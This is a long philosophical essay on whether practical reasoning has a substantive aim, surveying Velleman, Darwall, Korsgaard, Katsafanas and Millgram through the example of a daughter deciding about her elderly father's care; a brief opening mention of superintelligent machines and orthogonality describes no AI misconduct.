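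In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that we could expect superintelligent machines to give up harmful goals in favour of morality only if there are objective moral truths, sufficiently intelligent agents can come to know them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but does not rule it out.

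Clarke-Doane argues that even if knowledge of value did motivate people, it would not settle what to do. He is responding to Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025), which holds that many of our evaluative claims express truths that are independent of our minds, and that we often know them. Clarke-Doane accepts this for the sake of argument, and largely agrees with it. He asks us to suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. There is also another property, which he calls "ought-twin", that a different community might use to guide its decisions. It is just as real as the property we call "ought", but we ought-twin to let the five die. Someone could know both what we ought to do and what we ought-twin to do, and still have to decide which to act on.

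It doesn't help to add that we ought to do what we ought to do, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do. A realist might say that "ought" refers to a more natural property, one that marks a deeper division in reality. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourites all happen to contain a particular chemical element. That community's word may then refer to a more natural property, but this doesn't show that its members have better taste in food. If calling a property "natural" is supposed to mean that we should go by it, he can ask why we should go by what is natural instead of what is natural-twin.

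The realist could also deny that there are any such twin properties. Clarke-Doane thinks we would still have to decide whether to be guided by the properties that remain. Or the realist could say that knowing what one ought to do is the same thing as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane asks whether this "settling" is another fact. If it is, it will have a twin too. If it isn't, then a commitment or intention ends deliberation, rather than further knowledge.

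He thinks non-cognitivists avoid the problem. On the version of non-cognitivism he has in mind, asking what one ought to do is asking what to do, so answering involves forming an intention and not just describing a fact. Since a person can't both kill the one and refrain from killing him, a decision settles what to do in a way that knowing two different "ought" facts does not.

The argument is convincing if its conclusion is only that knowing a fact is different from making a decision. It is less worrying for someone like Ana, who already wants to do what she ought to do. She doesn't need a further fact to choose "ought" over "ought-twin", because she is already committed to following "ought". But then the existence of truths about value cannot explain her commitment to them. A member of the other community could be just as reflective and well informed, and be committed to acting on "ought-twin"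 instead.

Belief seems to work differently. Clarke-Doane intends his argument to also cover what people ought to believe. But if Shah is right about transparency, Ana can settle what to believe without first asking what she ought to believe.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that people need knowledge of value to make good decisions. To decide to help a drowning child, a person needs to know that the child is drowning and that she can reach him, but not that helping would be good. Williams thought that someone who stopped to check this would have "one thought too many". Ana's thoughts about her father's garden and his time in hospital may likewise be all she needs, though they fit the realist's account of her no better than the Humean's.

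## Why a purely formal goal may guide nothing

Velleman argues that a goal described only as doing whatever one ought to do is not a goal at all. Suppose Ana tells a friend that she is trying to do the right thing about her father. If she can say only that the right thing is whatever she ought to do, her friend still has no idea what she is looking for. If Velleman is right, the value claim may hold of every reflective agent only because the aim it describes has so little content.

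### Winning, the quarry and the answer

Velleman defines the formal object of an enterprise as a goal stated solely in terms that depend on the concept of being that enterprise's object. Winning is the formal object of a competitive game, because winning just means succeeding in the competition. A substantive object is a goal we can state in other terms.

| Enterprise | Formal goal | Substantive goal |
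|---|---|---|
| Chess | Winning | Checkmating the opposing king |
| A hunt | Catching the quarry | Catching a fox |
| A question | Giving the answer | Saying when the bus leaves |
| Deciding what to do | Doing the right thing | ? |

The goals in each row are compatible. Checkmate, for example, is what winning at chess consists in. Velleman claims that anything with a formal goal must also have a substantive one. If someone set out a board and some counters for a game whose only object was to win, you couldn't play it well or badly, because nothing you did would count as winning. Velleman thinks a hunt for something described only as "the quarry" would have the same problem, and that "What is the answer?" is not by itself a complete question.

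Velleman uses the distinction in a dispute about Williams. Christine Korsgaard had pointed out that when a consideration fails to move someone, the fault may lie with the person rather than the consideration. So perhaps the father's loneliness is a reason for Ana's brother, and he is irrational if it doesn't move him. But anyone who says so has to justify the claim that every rational agent must care about such things. They could try to avoid this burden by saying only that a rational agent must be inclined to do whatever reasons support. Nobody could object to that, but Velleman replies that it is trivial until somebody explains what counts as a reason.

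### What practical reasoning could aim at

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practical reasoning typically asks what one ought to do, or what it would be best to do. Velleman thinks that descriptions like these leave the goal unspecified or else take a controversial view of what matters. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Practical reasoning can succeed or fail, so it must have an object.
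2. Nothing can have a formal object without a substantive one.
3. "What to do", "the best thing" and "what reasons support" either describe the object formally or express some substantive value.
4. If they are formal, they don't tell us what success consists in.
5. If they express a substantive value, someone has to justify the claim that every rational agent ought to care about it.
6. So nobody can say what practical reasoning aims at and avoid the burden of justification.

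The third step needs the most defence. Ana could toss a coin if any action would do, so she must want the correct one. But then "what to do" is just a name for whatever she is looking for, and Velleman compares her to someone whose search has no object except "figuring out where to look". "The best thing to do" has the same problem if it means whatever meets the standard for this piece of reasoning. If it instead means the action that contributes most to her own welfare, or to everyone's, it is a real goal, but she could reasonably ask why it should be hers.

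Perhaps she is looking for the rational thing to do. Velleman answers that a rational action, in the general sense, is one that competent practical reasoning would lead to. Competent reasoning is reasoning that tends to succeed, and it succeeds by reaching its object. If its object is rational action, the definitions are circular. A beginner would learn nothing about a game if we told him only to try to play it competently. Saying that she is looking for the action that reasons support doesn't help either, because to justify an action is to show that it meets some standard of correctness, and we still don't know the standard.

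One could break the circle by defining competent reasoning as a procedure, such as listing the pros and cons, imagining each outcome and waiting a day. This definition would be substantive, but someone would then have to justify the procedure. Velleman doubts that anyone can extract the missing standard from the concept of a reason, just as nobody could work out the object of a game from the concept of winning. He offers this as grounds for doubt, not as a proof. He calls himself "a fainthearted externalist", meaning that he would like reasons not to depend on people's inclinations but expects this to be very hard to establish.

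### Kant's way out

Velleman allows that a formal concept of a reason might exclude some considerations that couldn't be reasons, without identifying which ones are. On his reading of Kant, practical reasoning aims at acting on any consideration whose being a reason would not entail a contradiction, much as a hunter might pursue anything that could possibly be a quarry.

Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. If needing money were a reason for anyone to make such a promise, nobody would believe these promises, and the man couldn't get money by making one. So Kant thinks his need is no reason to make it. Such a test might rule out Ana persuading her father to move by falsely promising that he can come home whenever he likes. But it wouldn't help much with her main question, because his safety and his wish to stay could both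 be reasons without contradiction, and the test doesn't compare them. The value claim is that she aims to give his wish the weight it really has. Excluding non-reasons is only a small part of that.

### Facts and values

Getting the facts right is a substantive goal by Velleman's standard. It is true that Ana's father was in the street if and only if he was in the street, and we can understand this without knowing anything about what makes inquiry successful. Some pragmatists could not explain truth this way, because they take truth to be whatever rational inquiry would eventually settle on. Velleman objects that on their view inquiry resembles a game whose only object is winning. He allows that the goal of inquiry might be something other than truth, such as explanatory power, so long as we can say what that is without defining it as the goal of inquiry.

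"Getting values right" is harder to classify. If it means only deciding successfully, the brother already has this aim, since he wants his decision about the house to succeed and thinks it will if he gets a good price. Velleman makes a similar point about the guise of the good. If "good" just means whatever an action aims at, then even Milton's Satan pursues the good, because he counts doing evil as success. If "good" means something more definite, it is no longer obvious that he does. The claim about values also has a formal and a substantive reading. The formal one is probably true of everyone who deliberates, but it doesn't distinguish Ana's concern for her father from her brother's concern for the price. The substantive one does distinguish them, but it makes the brother look like a counterexample.

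### Darwall on belief and choice

Darwall (2003), in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, argues that this difference between facts and values is fundamental. He starts from G. E. Moore's 1903 open question argument. Moore observed that if someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, so the words do not seem to mean the same thing. Darwall extends this argument to any goal described without evaluative or normative terms. For example, Ana can fully understand the goal of helping her father live as long as possible and still ask whether she has any reason to pursue it.

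She can't raise the same doubt about truth, since, as Shah pointed out in his work on transparency, finding that her father was in the street settles whether to believe it. Yet "true" doesn't mean "what one ought to believe", so the claim that truth bears on what one ought to believe is not a tautology. Darwall therefore says that belief has both a formal aim, believing as one ought, and a substantive aim, truth. He thinks desire and choice have only formal aims, the desirable and the choiceworthy.

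Darwall takes the term "substantive" from Velleman but asks more of a substantive goal. For Velleman, we need only be able to state the goal without describing it as the goal. Darwall also requires that it settle what to believe or choose. Checkmate meets Velleman's condition but not Darwall's, because a parent playing chess against a small child can sensibly ask whether to aim for it. Velleman thinks that action has a substantive goal, conscious control of one's own behaviour. Darwall could reply that people can still ask whether such control is worth having.

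Darwall thinks an appeal to value still leaves open what an agent should do. Moore held that some states of affairs ought to exist for their own sake, and that the right action is whichever one makes the world best. On Darwall's view, a person can accept that an action would make the world better and still ask whether there are reasons against it that have nothing to do with producing good states. Suppose you are standing on someone's toe. He might point out that his pain is bad, which gives anyone a reason to relieve it. Or he might demand that you move your foot. This gives you in particular a reason, which depends on his standing to make the demand, not on how good it would be for the pain to stop.

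Ana's father could also tell her either that he would be miserable in a care home or that it is his house and he isn't leaving. Someone who aimed only at good outcomes would take account of his misery but might miss his authority to refuse. So if Ana is trying to get values right, "values" should cover more than the goodness of outcomes.

Darwall concludes that no external goal governs practical reason, and that reasons for action can be based "nowhere but within norms of free practical reflection itself". He connects this with a kind of freedom that people have as agents but not as believers. Ana can step back from even her best-informed desires and ask whether to promote what they make seem valuable, but she can't ask in the same way whether the truth about her father matters to what she should believe about him.

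However, an open question may not show that much. People could sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was. Choice might likewise have a substantive aim that nobody could discover just by understanding the word "choice". Darwall's argument makes it doubtful that the concept of choice includes such an aim, but the nature of choice might still include one.

### From finding out what to do to what makes it right

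In *The Similarity Hypothesis in Metaethics*, Christopher Cowie examines whether Darwall's contrast shows that norms for belief and norms for action are different kinds of thing. The similarity hypothesis is that they have the same basic nature, so that if our attitudes are the source of one, for instance, they are also the source of the other. Philosophers often rely on some such claim. Terence Cuneo argues that without moral facts there would be no epistemic facts, and that since there are epistemic facts, there are moral facts too. Anyone who argues by analogy from the fact claim to the value claim needs something similar.

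Cowie reconstructs Darwall's argument in four steps and adds a fifth to bring out the threat to the hypothesis.

1. Because belief has a substantive aim, theoretical reason answers to an external standard, truth, which closes deliberation.
2. Because desire has no substantive aim, practical reason doesn't answer to any such standard.
3. So practical reason must have its basis in the norms of free practical reasoning.
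4. Theoretical reason, by contrast, does not have its basis in the norms of free theoretical reasoning.
5. So the two have fundamentally different kinds of basis.

Cowie notices that a standard can be "external" to reasoning in two ways. The first concerns how we find things out. When Ana knows that her father was in the street, she needs no further reasoning to discover that she ought to believe it. The second concerns what makes something true. Whether her father was in the street does not depend on anyone's reasoning about it.

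The second step is plausible if it means that Ana has to do some practical reasoning to discover what she ought to do. Almost everyone, including realists, can agree with that. But the third step seems to be about what makes an action the right one, and Cowie objects that this doesn't follow. A realist can say that desire aims at the desirable, grant that this aim is merely formal, and still hold that what is desirable has nothing to do with how anyone reasons. If Darwall's argument worked, realists who said this would be contradicting themselves, which Cowie finds very hard to believe.

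To repair the argument, Darwall would need a further premise that if a practice has a merely formal aim, correctly applying its own norms determines what achieving that aim consists in. Cowie says he has no argument for or against this premise. But a treasure hunt looks like a counterexample. The organizer hides a tin of biscuits and tells the children only to find the treasure. The tin is the treasure because the organizer chose it, not because the idea of a treasure hunt implies it or because the children search well. A defender of the premise could correctly answer that nobody has chosen an object for deliberation in this way. But the realist thinks value can settle what counts as success without anyone's choosing it, and the defender can't use the premise to rule this out without assuming that the realist is wrong.

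Another argument in Darwall's article raises a serious difficulty for Moore but doesn't fill the gap in the third step. Darwall holds that "ought" makes sense only where someone could follow or break a norm, so a state of affairs can't in itself be something that ought to exist. When we say that it ought to exist, we must mean something like "people ought to want it or care about it." The gap remains because people can follow a norm that their own reasoning did not create.

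Cowie is unsure that Darwall has given any reason to reject the Similarity Hypothesis. He thinks the argument may well refute an expanded version of it, on which we also come to know what to believe and what to do in similar ways. He quotes Guy Fletcher's suspicion that although cultures differ about what counts as evidence, none has a coherent set of norms for belief that differs from ours as much as some ethical norms appear to. We might expect this if belief has an aim that everyone who understands belief can recognize, and desire has no such aim. Cowie adds that such a difference could support conclusions about the nature of these norms, as moral disagreement did for Mackie, but that this would take much more work.

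If Cowie is right, Darwall's contrast doesn't refute the value claim, but the fact claim does little to support it. Ana only has to understand the question of where her father was that night to know what would make an answer correct, but she may understand the question of how much his wish to stay should count and still have no idea what would make an answer to it correct.

### Looking for something before knowing what it is

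In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he can look for virtue without knowing what it is. Velleman's argument raises a similar worry, and the most promising reply is that people often look for things without knowing what they are. Suppose a child joins a card game that nobody has explained to her. She wants to win, but she can describe her goal only as "winning". That goal still guides her. She watches which cards the others are pleased to pick up, and she plays a king to see who groans. The game has a substantive goal, as Velleman requires, but she can start trying to achieve it before she knows what it is.

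Ana may be in a similar position. When she first asks whether her father has a good life at home, she might think mainly of meals and falls. After a few visits, she realizes that the unwashed plates bother her much less than his no longer phoning his friends. In trying to answer her question, she has learned something about what she was looking for. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds a related idea in Aristotle, for whom a person's choices seem to reflect some specification of the human end, so that a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his misconceptions. On this view, he and a better man may both be trying to live well, but with very different ideas of what that involves.

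The guise of the good offers another defence of formal goals. Tenenbaum's *The Guise of the Good* describes truth as the formal aim of belief, and compares this with a version of the thesis on which the good is the formal aim of action. He seems to use "formal" somewhat differently from Velleman, since truth is more than whatever inquiry happens to be looking for. Still, "Believe what is true" would be useless advice to Ana when she wonders whether her father was in the street. To follow it, she has to ask the neighbour what he saw and check the shoes for mud. If an aim as general as truth can guide her by leading her to the evidence, perhaps the good can guide her by leading her to look at his garden and remember how he was in hospital.

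This works only if there is something for her to find. Everyone agrees on what would make it true that he was in the street, and therefore on why mud is evidence that he was. But people who agree on every fact about his life might still disagree about how much his wish should count, and a Humean doubts that anything beyond their own ends makes one of them right. Similarly, if four children sat down with a pack of cards, each wrongly believing that the others knew the rules, they could watch each other all afternoon and never learn how to win.

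A value realist will say that value supplies the rules. If there are facts about how much things matter, Ana's question has a substantive object, and she can look for it before she can say what it consists in. This answers Velleman's argument about whether practical reasoning has a goal. His examples of empty enterprises don't count against it, because in those examples there is nothing to find. But the realist still has to meet the burden in his fifth step by explaining why deliberation should answer to these facts. If Clarke-Doane is right, even if Ana knew what she ought to do, that would not settle for her what to do.

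The goal can also be given content without assuming that value is independent of us. According to a review of Tenenbaum's book *Appearances of the Good*, a person's conception of the good is correct if she has formed it from her desires by the proper procedures. Ideal agents could follow these procedures and reach different but equally correct conceptions. Tenenbaum calls a good impersonal if it would belong to all of these conceptions, and personal if it would belong only to some. This explains how a formal goal could acquire content as people deliberate. But Velleman would ask what justifies the procedures. Whether the brother must care about the father's happiness would also depend on whether it turned out to be an impersonal good.

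In *Velleman's autonomism* (2001), Philip Clark defends what he calls a naive view, on which a person has a reason to do something because doing it is connected to her own good life. A good life is a more definite goal than "the right thing", but the father's happiness would then matter to the brother only if it had some place in a good life for the brother.

Even if the realist is right that value fills in the goal, the brother has to have that goal. The child at the card table would be delighted to learn the rules because she had been trying to win that game from the start. But if someone convinced the brother that his father's wishes mattered a great deal, he might answer that he had only been asking how to get what he wanted. In that case, his question, "What should I do about the house?", was about his own ends, and he could answer it correctly without learning anything about value.

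## Substantive goals and the many kinds of agency

Three philosophers have tried to identify a specific goal that every agent already has. David Velleman proposes self-understanding, Christine Korsgaard proposes making oneself into a unified agent, and Paul Katsafanas proposes a combination of stable self-approval and overcoming obstacles. If one of them is right, Ana's brother has a goal besides getting a good price simply because he acts, and that goal might commit him to caring about more than the price.

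It is hard to find a goal that is present in every action and still has interesting consequences. Katsafanas illustrates this with driving. If driving meant operating a vehicle while trying to obey the law, every driver would have a reason to stop at red lights, but people can drive without trying to obey the law. Defining driving as just operating a vehicle covers every driver but gives them no reason to stop at red lights. So a philosopher may be tempted to defend a thin account of action and then derive norms from a richer one. Katsafanas thinks Velleman and Korsgaard both do this.

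### Making sense to yourself

Suppose Ana starts crying in her father's kitchen without knowing why. Then she realizes the pile of unopened birthday cards has upset her, and she sits down and has a good cry. Velleman uses a similar case in his book *How We Get Along*, and returns to it in *Symposium on How We Get Along* (2014), by Clark, Schapiro and colleagues. He thinks the crying has become an action, because her understanding of it helps to keep it going. If she had found nothing to cry about, she would have wondered what was going on and her tears would have tailed off.

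In 1996 Velleman described the goal of action as conscious control of one's own behaviour. In later work he describes it as self-understanding, or doing what makes sense to oneself. The two descriptions are close, since Ana gains control of her crying through her idea of what she is doing. Katsafanas reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. People who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. Ana doesn't work out that she is walking to the bus stop by watching her feet.
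2. The best explanation is that agents want to know what they are doing. They satisfy this desire by forming an expectation about what they will do and then acting so as to fulfil it.
3. So this desire helps to cause every action, and that is part of what makes something an action.
4. So every action aims at self-understanding.
5. Since aims give reasons, agents have reason to do what they will understand themselves as doing.

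Ana goes to the bus stop to see her father, not to understand herself. Velleman compares self-understanding with efficiency, which people can pursue only while pursuing some other goal. In the same way, Ana wants to see her father and also wants to go about it in a way that makes sense. "Making sense" here means that her motives, habits and character would explain what she does, not that she has good reasons for it.

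Velleman has another argument that every agent has a desire to make sense to themselves. People can disown much of what moves them, as when someone blames an offensive remark on drink. Frankfurt's appeal to higher-order desires leads to a regress, because people can disown those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* explains that Velleman stops the regress with the desire to act for reasons, which nobody can disown and still be an agent. He spells this out as the desire to make sense to oneself. Gary Watson replied that stopping the regress doesn't require a desire that people can't disown.

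Kieran Setiya thinks that Velleman has picked the wrong aim, and so rejects his theory of reasons. Setiya explains the first step of the argument by saying that intending to do something already involves believing that one is doing it, and that this belief can move a person without a desire for self-understanding. Ana's intention to walk to the bus stop would then be enough for her to know that she was walking there. This objection is serious because an argument from the best explanation fails if another explanation is just as good and assumes less.

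Velleman can cite psychological research on cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. But according to the encyclopedia, these people don't realize what they are doing and get upset when someone points it out. It would be odd if their desire to understand themselves influenced them only when they didn't understand its influence.

### Whether all agents share one motive

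In the symposium, Clark grants Velleman his account of action and of reasons, but argues that it still doesn't give all agents the same motive. Anyone who searches for her keys wants to find her keys, and anyone who searches for her dog wants to find her dog, but it doesn't follow that all searchers want to find the same thing. Similarly, when Clark cooks shrimp Alfredo, he may be trying to cook it in a way that makes sense to him. A person who has never heard of the dish has no such aim, but she is still an agent. Perhaps everyone who acts is trying to make sense of some behaviour or other, without all sharing a single motive.

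This matters to Velleman because he agrees with Williams that reasons depend on people's motives. He hopes that reasons can still be objective if some of them depend only on a motive that every agent must have. Clark adds that even a shared motive wouldn't guarantee objective reasons, because what makes sense to each person might always depend on desires that others lack.

Velleman replies that Clark has made the aim too narrow. Before Clark has decided to cook shrimp, he can't be guided by the aim of cooking shrimp intelligibly. He is choosing between cooking it and doing something else, and he wants to do whichever makes more sense. Searching is different, since someone who is only wondering whether to look for her keys may not yet have any aim of finding them. Velleman's reply shows that the aim has to cover all the options in a choice. It is less clear that a person has a single aim covering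 every choice she makes, rather than acquiring a new one each time.

### How much self-understanding requires

The brother wants the money from the house, has always liked money, and could easily explain himself. Velleman accepts that an agent can be like this. He says the norms of agency "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it". He expects them to favour it because people understand themselves more easily when they share a way of life and a simple idea of what people are like, and he thinks communities gradually develop both. He calls the result "kinda Kantian". But this is a prediction about how communities will develop over a long time, and it doesn't give the brother a reason to visit his father this week.

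Velleman's view also requires that more self-understanding be better than less, since he thinks the better reason is the one that would give a person the better grasp of what she is doing. Katsafanas objects that someone can want to know about the Second World War and be satisfied with a popular history. Likewise, if every action aims at some self-understanding, it doesn't follow that agents want as much of it as possible, and the brother may be content with very little.

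The aim does favour getting some facts right. If Ana tells herself that she is moving her father for his safety when she mainly wants a rest, she misunderstands what she is doing. But Tamar Schapiro notes an exception in the symposium with Clark and colleagues: Velleman lets people cultivate a false belief that they are brave if the belief will make them brave. He can say that such a belief makes itself true, but the person still has to start out wrong about herself. Facts about other people matter to self-understanding only when they help to explain what the person is doing.

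The aim of understanding, in Velleman's sense, seems not to include getting values right. The coherent Caligula has consistent values and knows exactly why he tortures people. He may understand himself much more easily than Ana understands herself, since she feels guilty whichever way she decides. A value realist will say that Caligula fails to understand why torture is wrong, but that objection relies on Schafer's sense of understanding rather than Velleman's.

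### Korsgaard on unity

Suppose Ana signs the care-home forms in a temper at three in the morning and tears them up at breakfast, saying that it wasn't really her decision. Korsgaard thinks this is partly right, because an action must come from the person as a whole, not from a part of her acting on its own. She compares a person to a state, which acts only when people follow the procedures in its constitution, so a few angry members of parliament can't pass a law by occupying the chamber at night and voting.

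Katsafanas sets out her argument in steps that come to something like this.

1. A movement is a person's action only if we can attribute it to her as a unified whole.
2. People who are conscious of their motives can step back from them, so they need a principle for choosing between them. "Act on the strongest desire" would be one.
3. We can attribute the action to the whole person only if her principle unifies her. Some principles do this better than others.
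4. Only the categorical imperative fully unifies a person. This is Kant's requirement to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow.
5. So the categorical imperative is the constitutive principle of action.

If Korsgaard's argument works, it yields far more than Velleman's does. She thinks she can derive "Enlightenment morality", including requirements to be honest and to help others. She also doesn't need to assume separately that aims give reasons, because she thinks agents commit themselves to the principle simply by acting.

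If an event is an action only when the categorical imperative governs it, it is hard to explain how anyone could act badly. Suppose Ana's brother tricks their father into signing over the house. On this view the trick wasn't an action, and it is hard to see how we could blame him for it. Peter Railton and Philip Clark have raised a version of this problem for constitutivists generally. If the same feature makes something an action and makes it a good one, every action is good.

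The usual reply is that trying is enough, as it is for playing chess. Korsgaard says that actions can unify people "to a greater or lesser degree", so the trick might count as the brother's action because it unifies him a little, and as a bad action because it doesn't unify him fully. This explains how bad action is possible, but Katsafanas thinks it creates a severe problem. If a little unity is enough for acting, the brother can act without committing himself to full unity, and Korsgaard needs that commitment to derive morality from agency.

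The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the political comparison. During the Second World War, the American government rationed goods and ran much of industry. In peacetime, liberal states leave a great deal to markets, and nobody attributes every market outcome to the state. Perhaps a person could also let her impulses compete most of the time and pull herself together only when she has to. Korsgaard answers that nobody can choose to have a character with fault lines, since our principles are supposed to hold us together "come what may". But Ana has lived for years with conflicting loyalties to her father and her job. She might reasonably deal with conflicts as they arise instead of looking for a principle that would hold her together in all circumstances.

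Unity does little to secure true beliefs about the world. A person could organize her whole life around a delusion and still act as a unified agent. Whether unity would secure correct values depends on the fourth step, the claim that only the categorical imperative fully unifies people. If that is true, someone who aims at unity has in effect adopted a standard for what to value. Without that step, Caligula looks about as unified as anyone could be. A value realist would also ask why the principle that best unifies Ana should be the right guide to how much her father's wish really counts.

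### Katsafanas on approval and resistance

Suppose the brother thinks he doesn't visit because he is busy, when in fact he is frightened of seeing their father confused. He approves of staying away, but he might stop approving if he knew why he was doing it. Katsafanas calls an agent "active" to the extent that she approves of what she is doing and would still approve if she knew more about her motives. He argues that this kind of activity is a constitutive aim of reflective action. That aim doesn't specify what people should approve of, so he adds a second, the aim of meeting and overcoming resistance, which he takes from Nietzsche and calls "will to power".

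Katsafanas's argument for the second aim depends on a distinction between drives and ordinary desires. If a man wants a particular shirt, his desire ends when he buys it. But if he has a drive to shop, he will soon want something else, because the drive is directed at shopping itself. He argues that drives keep people looking for new objects and therefore new obstacles. If drives produce all human actions, every action aims at overcoming resistance.

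The two aims together produce norms. To be fully active, people have to approve of their motives, including the will to power. So they have reason to prefer challenging projects that they can manage, and to give up values that conflict with seeking challenges. Even the suffering in a hard struggle counts as good. Not everyone will draw this conclusion. Schopenhauer agreed that people strive without end, but thought it made life a nightmare.

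Leffler (2016), in *The Foundations of Agency*, gives counterexamples to both aims. In one, a mugger shoots at a man and misses, but the bullet ricochets and hits the man. The mugger would still approve of what he did if he learned more about his motives, so he seems fully active, even though he hit his target by luck. Katsafanas could reply that the mugger was active in firing and merely lucky in hitting. Leffler's example of a detached observer is harder to answer. The observer watches his own thoughts and desires pass by and approves of whatever they lead him to do, so he meets the condition for being active even though he contributes nothing.

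Leffler also argues that a person's approval of his actions hardly puts him in control if a manipulative politician or priest gave him the values behind it. Katsafanas might exclude such values if they conflict with the will to power. But he would then have to say that religious ascetics are less than fully active, because their values also conflict with seeking power, even though they appear to have remarkable control over themselves.

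The second aim is less plausible, because people who watch a sitcom or chat with a friend don't seem to be looking for resistance. Katsafanas replies that some easy actions are part of larger and more difficult ones. Moving a pen across a page is easy, for example, but writing a book isn't. He also says that even a sitcom offers a little resistance, since viewers have to pay attention. Leffler answers that encountering resistance is different from aiming at it. A shelf holding up a book resists gravity without aiming to. If the picture flickered, viewers would have more resistance to overcome, but they would just be annoyed.

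Katsafanas cites evidence that people find most satisfaction in activities that are neither too easy nor too hard. This supports the claim that challenges can be rewarding, but not that people seek them in every action. When Ana fills in the care-home forms, she wants to finish them, and she would be delighted if somebody else had already done half. Leffler thinks ordinary desires explain many actions well, and would rather build a constitutivist theory on those desires, along the lines of Smith's ideal agent.

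Of the three proposals, Katsafanas's first aim comes closest to including a concern for facts, because it requires that a person would still approve of her action if she knew the truth about her motives. But it covers no other facts. The brother could know his motives thoroughly and still be wrong about whether their father eats. The second aim gives people a way to criticize their values, but it tests those values by whether they get in the way of seeking challenges. A value that favored cheating a suspicious old man out of his house might pass that test, since the cheating could be challenging.

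### Millgram's several kinds of agency

Elijah Millgram thinks that these philosophers are wrong to look for one structure in all actions. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden 2018) discusses a 2010 paper in which Millgram compares action with games. Wittgenstein argued that games resemble one another in various ways but have no single feature common to all of them. If he was right, even people who could do nothing but play games would not have to play in any particular way. Millgram suggests that action may be like this, and calls his view "pluralism about action".

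Millgram also compares theories of action with styles of computer programming. Programmers had to invent structured programming, and it would be silly to argue that programs must by their nature have that structure. He thinks structured action is an achievement too, and that philosophers should ask what ways of controlling our behaviour we could develop and what we would gain from them, instead of asking what actions essentially are.

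In *Segmented Agency* (2013), Millgram argues against the idea that a good agent is unified. His main target is Michael Bratman, who thinks that people govern themselves through long-term policies about what to count as a reason. Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s whose policies are to trust his old supervisor, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of career decisions. Then the professor loses his post. His supervisor tells him that things will improve. The rumours about people who have been arrested are outlandish. By all his policies he should stay, but he has to drop them to save his life.

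If a decision is a person's own only when it comes from his policies, then dropping them all can't fully be his own decision. Millgram thinks the opposite, because the professor who leaves is thinking for himself. He compares the professor's decision with a scientific revolution, in which scientists abandon their old standards for judging a theory. Some philosophers find it hard to see how abandoning those standards could be rational, though scientific revolutions include some of the best thinking in science.

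Millgram explains this by saying that people are "serial hyperspecializers". A person learns to live in one niche, with its own skills and standards, and may later have to leave it for another. An academic philosopher might follow journal rankings closely for ten years and then move to a job where nobody has heard of those rankings. Each segment of life can have its own policies, but no policy connects all the segments, because people can't anticipate the later ones and so can't plan for them.

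*Bounded Agency* (2019) describes agency as staying on a mission despite interference. If Ana kicks a ball across a car park towards her car, the wind may carry it off course, but if she walks there herself, she will allow for the wind and step around any children in her way. Millgram argues that there are different ways of staying on course, each of which works only in some environments.

- Goal-driven agents pursue what they want. A social climber who cares only about his standing among the nobility has nothing left to do after a revolution abolishes it.
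- Planning agents stick to their plans. This works well in an orderly society, but in a failed state or extreme poverty they can hardly carry out any plan.
- Feedback-driven agents do more of whatever is going well, so they can find new goals when the old ones stop mattering. They are also vulnerable to addiction, since a drug can act directly on their sense of how things are going.

Ana's father can no longer plan much, but he notices what goes well, and on good days he drifts out to the garden and finds something to do. Millgram's approach would lead us to ask what sort of agent he still is and where he can manage, rather than to compare him with an ideal planner and judge him a badly damaged agent. He might manage much less well in a care home, even if the staff looked after him perfectly.

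Millgram also doubts that we understand what an ideal agent would be. To pursue its mission everywhere, it would have to change from one kind of agent into another. But a goal-driven agent keeps going because of its goals, and it is unclear why it would still care about the same mission after becoming a different kind of agent. Woody Allen's character Zelig, who fits in wherever he goes, raises the same problem. He would fit in out of fear in a hostile society and out of enthusiasm in an idealistic commune, so it is hard to say that he has one mission. This is awkward for Smith, whose ideal agent has to remain ideal through large changes in its desires and circumstances.

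### Whether the kinds share a core

If Millgram is right, discovering the goal of one kind of agency won't help a constitutivist. Ana might be that kind of agent and her brother another kind, with different standards for each. An argument that assumed every agent aims at some definite thing would have a false premise.

However, Walden thinks pluralism is very hard to prove. Exceptions to Velleman's or Korsgaard's theory might show only that nobody has yet found what agents share. A long run of failures doesn't settle the matter either, because if agents are as varied as Millgram believes, we probably can't generalize about them from the cases philosophers have failed to explain so far.

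Arguments that agency has no fixed nature tend to imply that it has one. Kant thought that reason frees people from the instincts that direct other animals. Sartre thought that the facts about a person never settle how she will live. Millgram thinks that people can reprogram themselves for a new niche. On each view, all human agents can decide for themselves what sort of life to lead. A constitutivist can reply that this ability is the core that the different kinds of agency share.

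Walden himself suggests that agency is like art, whose boundaries people never stop disputing. Artists have to do something new that somebody can still recognize as art. Similarly, people invent new ways to live, most of which depend on other people's recognition. A person can't be a French professor without students and colleagues who treat her as one. Walden hopes to show that agents must therefore give other people some standing in how they live, as morality requires, though he says he has only sketched the argument. Our dependence on somebody's recognition isn't enough to establish that conclusion. The brother needs the estate agent and the buyer to recognize him as a seller, and he can get that without listening to his father.

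Other candidates for the core are even thinner. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, holds that action is movement that the mover controls, and that control can take different forms, roughly as something coloured can be red or blue. Candace Vogler thinks that nearly every action has steps leading to an end, like slicing the fruit and adding the dressing to make a salad. Either account could be true of every kind of agent that Millgram describes. But Vogler concludes that a person can be thoroughly vicious without being irrational. So a constitutivist can defend a shared core against Millgram, but the easier that core is to defend, the less it seems to imply about what people should care about.

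It may also be a mistake to expect a single theory of agency. Mosdell (2012) argues in *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents* that we need several models of our own agency and can't fit them neatly together. True theories remain true when we combine them, but a model gets some features right by distorting others, as a plastic model of the blood vessels does. Perhaps Velleman has a good model of Ana's crying, Korsgaard of her tearing up the forms, and Katsafanas of someone climbing a mountain. We could then keep all three models, but we would have to give up the claim that any of them has found the goal of every action.

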